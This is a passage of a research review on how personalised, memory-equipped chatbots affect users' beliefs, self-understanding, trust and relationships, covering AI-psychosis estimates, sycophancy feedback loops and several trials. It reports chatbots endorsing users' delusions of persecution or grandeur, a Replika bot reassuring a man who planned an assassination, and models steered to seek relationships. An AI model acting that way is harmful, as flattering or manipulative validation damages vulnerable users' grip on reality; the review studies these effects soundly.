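The most widely cited estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week and 0.01% of messages. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts the user figure to roughly 560,000 people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. It also argues that "AI psychosis" is a questionable name, since most cases involve delusions without hallucinations or disordered thought.

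The 560,000 would include people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT and an unknown number who are not ill. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, a very accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, if 0.01% of users really showed such signs and the detector caught all of them, it would reach 0.07% by wrongly flagging just six in every 10,000 of the others.

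The 28 patients Bergson and colleagues found are 0.013% of those who received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and April 2026. This figure can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's, though the researchers write that it "converges" with it, because theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years and OpenAI's is a share of all users in a week. The true number at Vanderbilt is probably higher, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had asked about chatbots and written down the answer. Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That model's notable sycophancy may have contributed, but chatbots were also becoming far more popular.

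Psychiatric News reports that the Vanderbilt team began its search after noticing more patients with delusions related to AI. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but he says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that it never came. Both impressions may be right, since a specialist team would notice 28 patients over three years even if they didn't amount to a wave.

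In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. In some of these, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or a user's grand spiritual identity, with words such as "CONFIRMED". Among conversations that users gave feedback on from late 2024 to late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs or values, or to take over their decisions, became more common. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, and the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its model on user approval could unintentionally make them more common.

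The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025. Chandra and colleagues, citing press reports, put the number of deaths linked to serious spirals at 14 or more. These counts include only people who came forward or made the news, so they don't give a rate. From these figures, severe episodes appear to be rare among users, probably well below one in a thousand, but the absolute number could still be large. Most of the cases also involved models from 2024 and 2025. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely than GPT-4o to challenge delusional ideas.

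### A loop that includes everyone

A similar loop could run through a whole population. Companies train models on what people write and prefer, people read what the models produce, and their writing then goes into the next round of training. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could entrench false beliefs, because people would mistake a model's repetition of their own opinions for independent support.

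In one mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes private, noisy measurements. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result, which people then treat as new evidence even though it already includes their own views. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the double counting outgrows the real evidence and the group settles on a wrong answer. Otherwise, everyone eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, the group goes wrong even if both weights are only just above 0.1.

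Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 agents, each played by a small language model, that kept consulting a supposed authority on questions such as whether population decline is good. The authority only summarised the agents' own opinions, and in every run they converged on an extreme view. Results from real users were less clear. In a year of conversations with older GPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Variety tended to drop more steeply after a model update. But when the researchers followed individual heavy users, only two of six measures showed a significant effect. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and the steeper drops after updates may have other causes, because an update changes much more than the opinions a model has absorbed.

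Qiu and colleagues suggest that personalising models would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their formula, N − 1 is 1 when there is a single user, so lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to be greater than 1. If the user trusts the assistant half as much as their own judgement, for example, the assistant must give the user's belief more than twice its proper weight. An ordinary adviser wouldn't do that, but a sycophantic one that treats its user's opinions as facts might.

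### What stored memory would add

Chandra and colleagues' simulated user has some protection while she still has doubts, because she sometimes voices them and the sycophantic chatbot then supports them. A stored user profile could remove this protection. Suppose the profile records that she thinks vaccines are dangerous, and sycophantic answers agree with the profile instead of her latest message. If π is the probability that an answer is sycophantic, the next report supports the falsehood with probability π + 0.4(1 − π), whatever she currently believes. With π = 0.5, an undecided user would hear support for it 70% of the time instead of 45%. This extension of the model is only an illustration, and real chatbots do take the latest message into account, but it shows how a profile could hold people to a view they were about to give up.

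Memory could also carry a spiral from one conversation into the next. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, the chatbot's earlier messages influenced its later ones. A new conversation with a generic chatbot starts without those messages, so the user has to make the case again. An assistant with memory may instead start from a note that the user has discovered a new branch of mathematics, and the user might mistake its familiarity with the idea for a second opinion. Bensal and colleagues found that some memory systems keep a user's mistaken view and drop the assistant's objection to it. A good note could instead weaken the spiral, for example by recording that a mathematician had found an error in the user's proof.

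The closest thing to a test is one person's account of a system they built for themselves. *When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes how Cheng wrote a long set of instructions for a commercial chatbot, including a file on Cheng's own values, attachments and self-image. Cheng instructed the model to ignore that file during analysis. Cheng also kept all the conversation history and often had the model look things up in it. After a night without sleep, Cheng finished the system and told a friend, "It can think for me, it can reflect for me."

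Within two days Cheng was handing decisions over to the chatbot. When a friend joined a screen-sharing session, Cheng typed the friend's words into the chatbot instead of answering them. Cheng had asked another friend for criticism because it would not come from an AI, but replied with text the chatbot had written. That friend noticed something robotic about the reply without knowing why. Cheng could describe what was happening quite accurately at the time, and used that understanding to defend the system. The episode eased after a friend interrupted it and Cheng slept with the help of medication, though Cheng went back to the system more than once.

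Cheng then built a second version, in which switching from emotional to analytical work meant deleting the conversation and starting a new one. No similar collapse occurred. Cheng and Song explain the difference by arguing that a language model gives some weight to all the text in its context, and that an instruction to ignore a passage can reduce its weight but never to zero. This is correct, but a weight above zero can still be too small to matter, so the argument doesn't establish that the personal file caused the earlier collapse.

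Other explanations are at least as likely. Cheng has a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder, and the paper acknowledges that a hypomanic episode can't be ruled out, though Cheng had been in remission for five years. The second system also differed in several ways besides the cleared history, and Cheng used it after sleeping and with a clear idea of what had gone wrong.

None of these studies varied stored memory while keeping everything else the same. The simulated chatbot of Chandra and colleagues has no memory between rounds, Jiang and colleagues added a profile to a single debate, and Mehta and colleagues did not compare users with memory on to users with it off. The evidence on spirals therefore mostly concerns agreeable chatbots in long conversations. Researchers could test the effect of memory without trying to induce delusions, which would be safer. They could ask people to spend several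 weeks discussing an everyday question on which they are undecided, and randomly assign half of them an assistant that remembers what they said.

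## What personalised AI does to self-understanding

The woman who is thinking of leaving her job has told her chatbot a lot about herself, and it has repeated some of it back to her as a diagnosis. She could ask a colleague about a claim concerning her manager, but a claim about her own character is harder to check because much of the evidence is in her memory and she has a stake in the answer.

Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, distinguishes self-knowledge, self-understanding and self-narrative. Self-knowledge is factual information about oneself, for example that the woman has worked at the hospital for nine years. Self-understanding is her interpretation of such facts, for example that she stayed out of loyalty. Her self-narrative is the story she forms about who she is and who she is becoming, perhaps that she is a loyal person who is finally learning to put herself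 first. The story depends on the facts, but it affects which facts she notices. She may remember turning down a better offer but forget that the job was in a city she disliked.

An AI can get the facts about a hospital worker right and still mislead her about what they mean. Her employment records show how long she has worked at the hospital, but they fit several explanations of why she stayed equally well, and each explanation supports a different story about her. Even a digital twin that predicted all her survey answers would not determine which story to tell.

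### How software turns records into a story

Software that describes a person has to select, arrange and interpret records about them. Osler's examples mostly come from technology older than chatbots. A fitness app counts steps because phones can count them fairly accurately, and steps then come to stand for fitness. Kindness and patience are left out of the description because no device counts them. Apple's Photos app arranges several years of family Christmases into a short film with sentimental music, which suggests a close and loving family. The app may have left out photos of angry faces, or the family may not have taken any during arguments. Spotify interprets its records openly when it gives listeners a "listening personality", such as the Connoisseur or the Time Traveller.

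A chatbot with memory can describe its users to themselves. The Melbourne doctor Grant Blashki (2026) writes in *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* that at the end of 2025 ChatGPT presented him, unasked, with three recurring themes from his 909 conversations that year. When he asked an assistant about a child's rash, it asked whether the child was a patient or one of his grandchildren. He could tell at once that the assistant was right about his having grandchildren, but the three themes are an interpretation, and another model might have found different ones. They also come only from what he uses a chatbot for, which may not be what matters most to him.

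### How the story can go wrong

Osler describes several possible harms, arguing from examples rather than experiments. Relevant research has mostly tested what models do, and much less often what happens to their users.

Misplaced clarity is the mistaken feeling of having understood oneself. Osler takes the idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who points out that understanding something gives people a pleasant "a-ha" feeling, which encourages them to stop inquiring. A neat number or label can produce the same feeling without the understanding. When the woman reads in her profile that she stays too long out of loyalty, the phrase seems to explain nine years of her life, so she doesn't ask whether she stayed because she needed the money or dreaded interviews. The Barnum effect shows only that people readily accept descriptions of themselves. Osler argues further that a chatbot's description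 makes them stop looking for a better one, but doesn't test this claim.

Narrative deference happens when a person lets someone else take authority over the account of an experience central to their own life story. The philosopher Eleanor Byrne introduced the term. In a typical case, someone who has lost their memory of an illness relies on a relative's version of it. Osler thinks people may defer to chatbots because they treat a chatbot partly as a conversation partner and partly as an impartial machine. Suppose a user describes an awkward conversation at work and Claude replies that having it was brave. The user had not thought of it that way, but may remember it as brave from then on. That example seems harmless, but a chatbot also learns from its training text what counts as a normal life, and could steer someone whose life is unusual towards a more conventional story.

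In the experiment that comes closest to measuring whether people abandon their own interpretations for a chatbot's, most participants said they had learned something new about themselves from ChatGPT's version of their life story. This shows that people accept a chatbot's interpretations, but not that they abandon their own. Researchers could test whether they do by having a chatbot contradict a participant's account of an event, then asking the participant about the event again a month later.

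Osler uses the term "narrative railroading" for steering that keeps a person on the track of their past behaviour. If someone watches a few pottery videos on TikTok, the app shows them more, and a passing interest may become part of who they think they are. To see how strong this effect could be, suppose a man likes pottery and running equally and has watched one video of each. The app picks each new video at random, in proportion to what he has already watched, and he watches whatever it shows him. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The share of pottery in his viewing eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. In half of cases, one subject ends up with more than three-quarters of his viewing, purely because of which videos came up early. The app's choices would then seem to match his taste well, and he might think so too.

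The calculation only illustrates the mechanism, because real people get bored and real apps add variety. The chatbot's half of that mechanism has some experimental support, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 narrowed its advice when it had a person's profile. How far users narrow their idea of themselves in response is unknown.

A stored record can also make people doubt their own memory. Osler describes someone whose phone keeps showing them happy pictures from an abusive relationship. People seldom photograph abuse, so the pictures show love and care, and the person begins to wonder whether they have misremembered. Osler calls this a form of environmental gaslighting because it undermines someone's confidence in their own account without another person trying to do so. A chatbot's memory could have the same effect if it had recorded a "supportive partner" from messages written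 on good days, and the danger is greater if the company that keeps the record has reasons to alter it. This harm is the least studied of the four, and it would be hard to study because a researcher would need to know what really happened.

Osler also worries that users may have too much control over their own story, which seems to contradict the worry about deference. If someone wrongly describes themselves as quiet, a sister will question it, while an agreeable chatbot usually won't. In an extreme case, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was later diagnosed with psychosis, believed he was a trained assassin. His Replika chatbot, which he treated as his girlfriend, reassured him of his abilities before he was arrested in 2021 for trying to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor Castle. As in other cases of psychosis, it is unclear what he would have done without the chatbot.

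Mirroring combines the two worries. The woman with the loyalty diagnosis controlled the story by supplying the description herself, then deferred to the chatbot by accepting the same description as an outside opinion. She would have been more careful with only her own view or only a stranger's, because people know that their view of themselves is partial and that a stranger may misjudge them.

### Whether anyone can be told who they are

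These harms all assume that the AI gets something wrong, but Leuenberger argues in *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, an extract from a 2024 book, that even a perfectly accurate AI would pose a problem. An AI that tells people who they are treats identity as something to discover, like a blood type. But people also shape who they are by making choices and deciding what matters to them, an idea Leuenberger takes from Jean-Paul Sartre and other existentialists. If the woman has not yet decided whether loyalty to an employer is a virtue or a weakness in her, the answer is not in any data about her. If she follows the AI's advice, she lets it decide for her but is still responsible for the result.

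Leuenberger accepts that an AI can act as a mirror and suggest courses of action, as long as users work out for themselves what the facts mean to them. One objection is that people have always taken advice about who to be from parents, priests and friends. Leuenberger replies that it is easier to judge whether to trust a person. If a friend recommends a date with his cousin, one can ask why, and judge whether he is competent, sober and well-meaning. It is much harder to find out why an AI made a recommendation or what its developer wanted. This point applies more strongly to the recommendation systems Leuenberger mainly discusses than to chatbots, which give reasons when asked, though those reasons may not match how the model arrived at its answer.

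Leuenberger also makes two predictions, though the extract offers no data for either. The first is that people who constantly let an AI choose their music, career or political candidate may forget how to choose for themselves, which is known as deskilling. The second is that a profile can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, as in the pottery calculation, so that someone's identity becomes fixed to match the software's first description of them. People often develop when something doesn't suit them, for example by taking up a new hobby after moving to a city that makes them unhappy. A system that always finds a good fit would remove such opportunities. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) extends the concern to assistants that act before anyone asks, such as one that picks a user's outfit for a date with someone a similar system chose.

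Bogdan-Andrei Lungu describes a related loop in "Machines looping me", a September 2025 article in *AI & Society*. Software builds a digital double of a person from their data and treats the person according to the double. The person's response becomes new data, which the software uses to update the double. According to Babeș-Bolyai University, where Lungu was then a doctoral student, the article's case study is mental health chatbots, which can constrain people's identities by reducing them to data profiles. Suppose someone mentions anxiety in their first week with such a chatbot. It asks about anxiety every evening, they answer, and after a month most of what it has stored about them concerns anxiety. They may be no more anxious than before, but both they and the chatbot now have a month of conversations suggesting that they are.

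Lungu's remedy is "de-looping", or interrupting such cycles and making the digital doubles visible to the people they describe. The article is a conceptual analysis, so it establishes that the loop can exist but doesn't measure how much it changes people. Pages where users can read and edit a chatbot's memory provide some of this visibility, but the evening questions may continue even after a user corrects the file.

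### Records that help people see themselves

A record that doesn't change with its owner's mood can also be very useful. Osler reports an argument by the philosopher Anna Bortolan about depression, which can make it hard for people to believe that they have ever felt any different or will again. A mood tracker might show them that earlier episodes lifted after a few weeks. The record helps because it contradicts how the person feels at that moment. A sycophantic chatbot with the same record in its context could still lose this benefit by agreeing with the depressed person's view of their life.

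The same kind of record could hold someone else back. Osler imagines a person who was depressed for many years and kept diaries, artwork and mood scores from that time. Once they feel better, the archive might make it harder for them to form a story about themselves in which they are content. Both cases are thought experiments, but they suggest that the benefit depends on whether a person needs to remember a pattern or outgrow it, which the software can't determine from the pattern itself. The evidence of benefit is firmer for physical symptoms. Some women report that data from tracking apps helped their doctors diagnose endometriosis, a condition doctors often miss.

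Talking to a chatbot could also help people step back from their thoughts, which psychologists call self-distancing. Research reviewed by Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Talking to an AI Mirror* suggests that self-distancing can improve self-awareness and emotional control. People also tend to give wiser advice to others than to themselves (Solomon's paradox). Therapists already create this kind of distance by asking clients to speak to an empty chair as if some part of themselves were sitting in it, and a chatbot could reply as that part. However, most of the evidence comes from exercises without AI, and Shirvani and colleagues warn that talking to oneself can also amplify negative emotions.

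### An adviser built on the user's own values

*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) makes an ambitious proposal for using personal data well. It describes a hypothetical adviser called iSAGE, a language model fine-tuned on material the user chooses, such as reflections on ethical questions, social media posts and records of past decisions. iSAGE would tell users which values their choices seem to express, what someone with those values would probably do next, how confident it was and why. Users could reject its account of them, and might learn from working out why they disagreed.

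In an example from Giubilini and colleagues, Alex cares deeply about her family, but her new job involves long hours and travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting her parents less often, and suggests video calls before her trips. It also reports that career seems to have overtaken family among her priorities over the past year, and Alex can decide whether she wants that. Giubilini and colleagues call this a "moral mirror". It would be useful because it shows a gap between Alex's self-image and her behaviour, which a flattering mirror would hide. They argue that people need such help because memory is often self-serving, and because people learn what they value partly by observing their own behaviour, which others may see more clearly.

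Giubilini and colleagues say that the proposal is theoretical and nobody has tested language models for this purpose. Its weakest assumption is that a model can infer values reliably. Alex may be visiting her parents less because they have started travelling too, so an accurate calendar could still lead the model to the wrong conclusion about her values. Park and colleagues' interviews were little help in predicting what people would do with money, and even records of actual behaviour would not show why people acted as they did.

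Even an accurate model of Alex's values might not help her improve them. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the difficulty the Anchoring Problem. Lang imagines an adviser that keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to be, and gives advice that brings the two closer. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian who hopes to return to the diet asks whether to eat the meat dish a generous host has offered. The adviser reminds them of their ideal, and they reply that they don't hold it. There are three possible explanations:

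- The adviser's models were wrong, and the user never held that ideal.
- The user has genuinely changed their mind.
- The user still holds the ideal but is making excuses, or doesn't realise that they hold it.

An adviser that sticks to its models (dropping anchor) would be wrong in the first two cases, while one that accepts whatever the user says (chasing the horizon) would be wrong in the third. Asking whether the user "never" held the ideal or "no longer" holds it helps distinguish the first two cases, if the user is honest and knows their own mind. But Lang concedes that a real change of values can sound almost exactly like an excuse.

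Lang also does not think the adviser should always side with the values a person endorses after careful thought. Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery, feels guilty about it and does it anyway. An adviser faithful to Huck's considered values would have told him to turn Jim in.

A model of someone's present values can help them live up to those values and notice where the values conflict. It can't show by itself that one of the values is bad, because that takes a standard from outside the model. Giubilini and colleagues suggest that users could get such a standard by consulting models of admired philosophers such as Peter Singer. But the user would choose the philosopher, and may well choose one they already agree with.

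Another approach is to start without preset values. *Rage against the authority machines* describes a Socratic adviser, proposed by Lara and Deckers, that would look for vague concepts, biases and logical inconsistencies in a user's reasoning. This could expose bad arguments, but a user who reasons consistently can still be cruel. Lang also doubts that such an adviser could be neutral, because something has to determine which questions it asks.

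Lang's own answer is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser accepts a small change in the user's values if the motive is clear, but asks for more explanation if the change is sudden, large and poorly explained. It can't overrule the user. This seems the best of the proposals, since a mistaken challenge only prolongs the conversation and the user still makes the decision. It could still be hard on people whose values change before they can say why, such as someone who is starting to leave a strict religion. It also needs a model that maintains a justified objection when the user pushes back, and chatbots often agree too readily.

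### Conversations with a copy of oneself

Most of the experimental evidence comes from studies of self-clones, which are chatbots that speak as their users. Several of the researchers were inspired by Michelle Huang's conversation with a chatbot version of her younger self. Shirvani and colleagues at the University of British Columbia ran the largest experiment described here, with 180 people who had mild mental health concerns.

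Each participant first spent about eight minutes comforting a chatbot that played a friend with self-doubt, which gave the researchers a sample of how the person wrote and supported others. Participants then talked for about ten minutes to one of three chatbots, all running on a GPT-4 model from early 2024. One played a counsellor called Sam and was given only the participant's name. The other two were self-clones that spoke as the participant's future self, who had come through the present difficulty. Both copied the participant's writing style, and one also used an analysis of how the participant gave support, such as whether they offered advice, compliments or sympathy.

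The main outcome was engagement, which the researchers measured by asking participants how interested and emotionally involved they felt and how well the chatbot suited their goals. They did not measure whether anyone's mental health improved.

| Group | People | Average engagement score |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor chatbot | 60 | 23.4 |
| Both self-clones, all participants | 120 | 22.4 |
| Style-only clone, participants who found it believable | 29 | 25.0 |
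| Clone with support analysis, participants who found it believable | 35 | 25.3 |
| Both self-clones, participants who did not find them believable | 56 | 19.3 (calculated from the other rows) |

The paper's abstract reports significantly higher engagement with self-clones, but this holds only for the 53% who rated their clone at least 3 out of 5 for believability. Among all participants, the difference was not significant, and average engagement was slightly lower with the clones than with the counsellor. People who did not find their clone believable scored about four points lower than those who talked to the counsellor.

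Comparing only the participants who found their clone believable with everyone in the counsellor group isn't a fair test either, because the counsellor group presumably still included people who would have disliked a clone. Participants also rated believability after the conversation, so some may have found the clone believable because they had enjoyed talking to it. The study is good evidence that self-clones divide people, but not that they engage people more than an ordinary supportive chatbot does.

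The participants' comments suggest why. The researchers had deliberately made the clones kinder and wiser than their users, to avoid copying harmful patterns of thought. Some people with a low opinion of themselves then couldn't recognise themselves in the clone. One wrote of the wise future self, "I find it difficult to believe that I could be that person." If this is common, a kind clone may work worst for the people who most need kindness. Others took the advice as their own, and one remarked, "I do give the best advice after all!" The clone was based on a few messages the user had written to an imaginary friend, so most of the wisdom probably came from GPT-4. This looks like narrative deference by a user who doesn't realise they are deferring, though one remark is little evidence of how often this happens.

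Ten weeks later, 66 of the 120 people in the self-clone groups talked to their clones again, and their engagement barely changed (22.0 the first time and 21.7 the second). This suggests novelty did not explain the first result, although people who disliked their clone may have been less likely to return.

The Future You experiments also use an imagined older self, but they aim to strengthen future self-continuity, the feeling of connection between one's present and future selves. People with more of it tend to make better financial decisions and do better in their studies. In earlier research without chatbots, bank customers who saw an artificially aged picture of themselves were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account. About 15 minutes of conversation with the first Future You chatbot reduced young adults' anxiety and negative emotions and increased their future self-continuity.

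In *Future You*, Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 people to talk for seven minutes to a text, voice or video version of their future self, or to a neutral voice chatbot. All three future selves increased future self-continuity, emotional well-being and motivation compared with the neutral chatbot. The video version, which showed participants an aged copy of their own face, made the future feel most vivid, but the formats did not differ significantly. With an average of 23 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

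The comparison with a neutral chatbot also can't show how much personal data contributed. The future selves drew on each participant's life story, but they also got people talking about a hopeful future, which a generic chatbot could do. A control group that talked to a stranger's cheerful future self would help separate the two effects.

Albrecht and colleagues found that people who rated the conversation as more persuasive also had higher future self-continuity (correlation 0.39). They warn that such systems could end up directing a person's sense of identity. To simulate a future self, the system has to invent decades of the user's life, and if it starts from what the user hopes for today, that is anchoring in Lang's sense. For example, a 20-year-old who wants to be a surgeon may meet a contented 60-year-old surgeon, although a contented teacher would have been just as possible.

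### What clinicians and users fear

Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues (2026), in *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being*, asked 16 mental health professionals and six potential users how to make therapeutic self-clones safer. Their framework for designers has three priorities. The first is to base a clone on an established therapy and decide whom it is for. The second concerns the clone's design, including how closely it should copy the user, whether it should be a mirror or a variant of them, and how involved a clinician should be. The third is to guard against harm, such as a clone that reinforces a user's negative beliefs about themselves, distorts their memories or blurs the line between their decisions and its own. The framework covers only people with mild difficulties, and the interviews provide informed opinion about what could go wrong but not evidence of how often it would.

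In an earlier study at the same university, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked 20 people about imagined scenarios involving AI clones. Some feared that a clone could exploit or displace them, a fear the researchers called doppelgänger-phobia. Others worried that having copies would weaken their sense of being one unique person, or that people would become too attached to clones of someone they knew. The singer Grimes reacted similarly to a real chatbot modelled on her, describing its command of her inner monologue as "terrifying".

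Many of the sceptics among the 180 people in the self-clone experiment had the opposite complaint, that the clone knew too little about them to be convincing. But those clones were based on only a name and a few minutes of messages. An assistant with years of someone's conversations, email and photographs would test the fear much better.

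## What trials show about users' trust, reliance and relationships

An assistant that knows its users might make them feel close to it, trust it too much or turn to it instead of their friends. In the most direct test of these worries, published in September 2026, Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned 992 people to a personalised or generic version of a chatbot. For five consecutive days, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking it for advice about their relationships. The researchers set the topics, which included personal boundaries, an old hurt, and a difficult conversation the person needed to have.

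One group used a chatbot that kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory group's chatbot had summaries of earlier sessions, and the survey group's had a persona written from a questionnaire. The two personalised groups agreed more strongly than the first group that the chatbot seemed to know them and tailored its answers, by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale with memory and 0.94 with the survey profile.

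The researchers preregistered their main outcomes, recording what they would test before they had the data. They also corrected these results for the number of tests, because running more tests makes it likelier that some differences will seem significant by chance. The table shows how the personalised groups differed from the generic one. The figures in brackets are Cohen's d, the difference divided by a standard deviation. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

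| Preregistered outcome | Memory | Survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot after the first session | −0.05 (−0.07) | +0.11 (0.15) |
| Self-rated depth of the conversation after the first session | −0.11 (−0.12) | +0.01 (0.01) |
| Impossible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.12 (0.05) | +0.17 (0.07) |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 (−0.08) | −0.07 (−0.07) |
| Regret about what they had shared | +0.08 (0.08) | +0.14 (0.13) |

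None of these differences was statistically significant. Closeness and depth did not grow faster in the personalised groups either.

The most informative result is on closeness, which participants rated by choosing one of seven pictures of two overlapping circles, where one circle stood for themselves and the other for the chatbot. In every group, closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points between the first day and the last. Averaged over the five days, the survey group felt 0.06 points closer to the chatbot than the generic group did, and the memory group felt 0.03 points closer. Given the margins of error, a true difference of more than about a third of a point is unlikely. Repeated use therefore increased closeness over the working week by more than personalisation plausibly could have.

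The result on over-reliance is weaker evidence. Participants had to list uses for a paperclip and believed they would earn money for each one that was physically possible. An assistant offered 20 suggestions, half of which the researchers considered impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Some of those judgements are debatable, since a magnetised paperclip can serve as a compass needle. People may also be more or less careful with advice on a marriage than with suggestions about paperclips.

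Participants in all groups also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and became more willing to act on its advice. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure. They are probably right, but the trial had no group that did not use a chatbot, and the topics may have contributed. The paper lists them in an order that starts with the ideal relationship and ends with old hurts and difficult conversations. If everyone discussed them in that order, the conversations would have become more intimate anyway.

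### Where personalisation made a difference

One preregistered difference remained significant after correction. Before and after the study, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking various people for personal advice. Comfort with human advisers fell over the week in the generic and memory groups but held steady in the survey group. Relative to comfort with the chatbot, comfort with asking an expert such as a therapist was 0.30 points higher in the survey group than in the generic group (d = 0.29). The 0.25-point difference for friends narrowly missed significance.

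Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a lot of information about someone seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to use it in place of a human adviser. But the survey group felt just as close to the chatbot as the others and found it just as friendly, which would be surprising if it had seemed more like a machine. Their lower inclination to replace a human adviser still matters because it goes against the fear that a chatbot that has more information about its users will draw them away from other people.

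The other comparisons were exploratory and not corrected for multiple testing. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey profile. The paper reports these as effect sizes (d) of −0.35 and −0.41, calculated by dividing by the variation that remains after allowing for each person's usual ratings. Dividing by the full spread of ratings would give about −0.23 and −0.26. By the fifth day, the gap had shrunk to less than 0.2 points in the survey group but was still about 0.25 points in the memory group.

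The researchers think this happened because people resist advice from a chatbot that seems to know them before they have got to know it. That can't explain the result in the memory group, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. But it had the same long instructions on how to personalise as the survey group's chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these instructions may explain the difference.

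The instructions also differed in how they told the chatbots to handle emotion. After a pilot in which the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional tone, the researchers told it not to. According to the paper, they did this for every group, but in the printed prompts, only the personalised chatbots are told to avoid catastrophising and to match the user's emotional intensity. If the researchers used these prompts, some of the differences between the groups may come from a calmer chatbot rather than from the use of personal data.

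Memory may also have led people to reveal more. Participants in all groups rated their conversations as equally deep, but Gemini counted an average of 3.34 personal disclosures in the memory group's messages and 3.04 in the generic group's (d = 0.25, just short of significance). The count also rose faster in the memory group, and the extra disclosures were mostly opinions and personal experiences. This effect is plausible because a chatbot with memory can ask about things users mentioned earlier. In a real product, the extra disclosures would be added to the memory, which could then prompt more.

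Some smaller results were mixed. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more suggestions from the *possible* half of the paperclip list than the generic group did. But at the end of the week, both personalised groups rated seeking advice from AI as less acceptable than the generic group did, by 0.22 points with memory and 0.15 with the survey profile. According to a caption in the paper, the survey profile may increase regret and memory makes the chatbot less creepy, but neither difference was significant. With this many outcomes, a few chance findings are likely.

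The trial's main limitation is its length. After five days, a chatbot's memory contains at most four conversations, all about relationships, whereas a regular ChatGPT user may have several years of conversations on many subjects. The researchers also told the personalised chatbots to use personal details subtly and not to guess at traits the person hadn't mentioned. The ban on emotional escalation was a sensible protection for participants, but it removed one way a personalised chatbot might do harm. The trial also did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with people.

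### Four weeks with a chatbot that remembers

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that reached similar conclusions about memory. In it, 1,996 British adults talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For half of them, the model received summaries of their earlier conversations. The researchers also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics, and varied how strongly the model encouraged them to form a relationship with it.

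They controlled this last factor with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. A multiplier of +1 made the model warm and personal, with jokes, claims to have feelings and signs of interest in the user, while −1 made it cold and formal. Users could not talk the model out of its assigned manner, though they often can when a developer sets it with a written instruction.

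Asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, people rated it 83.6 out of 100 when it had memory and 33.0 when it didn't. But memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it, or on their emotional and social health after four weeks. It did shift their view of the AI slightly from tool towards friend, by 3.0 points out of 100, and made AI in general seem more conscious, by 4.5 points.

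The AI's manner had much larger effects. Relationship-seeking models scored 14.5 points higher than relationship-avoiding ones on the friend scale, and 11.0 points higher on seeming conscious. Even when the AI had no memory, users rated relationship-seeking models 13.2 points more personalised. People's feeling that an AI knows them is therefore an unreliable sign that it has information about them. This also makes it hard to learn about the effects of personalisation from surveys of ordinary users.

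In the first session, users found the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had fallen to 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder at the end of each week's conversations, and their sadness increased faster with the warmer models. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the finding in addiction research that people can keep wanting something they like less and less. They classed 23% of participants as following that pattern, and estimate that the warmer models produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of the colder ones. The classification depends only on whether each person's ratings went up or down, so it includes people whose feelings hardly changed.

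None of this improved users' wellbeing. People who spent the month on emotional topics ended it in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). People in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once did about as well as the emotional group, so Kirk and colleagues think emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere, rather than harmed them. This comparison is less secure because they did not assign people to the two studies at random.

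Exposure had different effects in the two trials. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness rose every day for five days. In the four-week trial, people's sense that the AI understood them and was connected to them fell by 1.7 points a week in all groups. The trials used different measures and models, so the results don't contradict each other, but a rise over five days may not predict what happens over months.

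### What agreement does without memory

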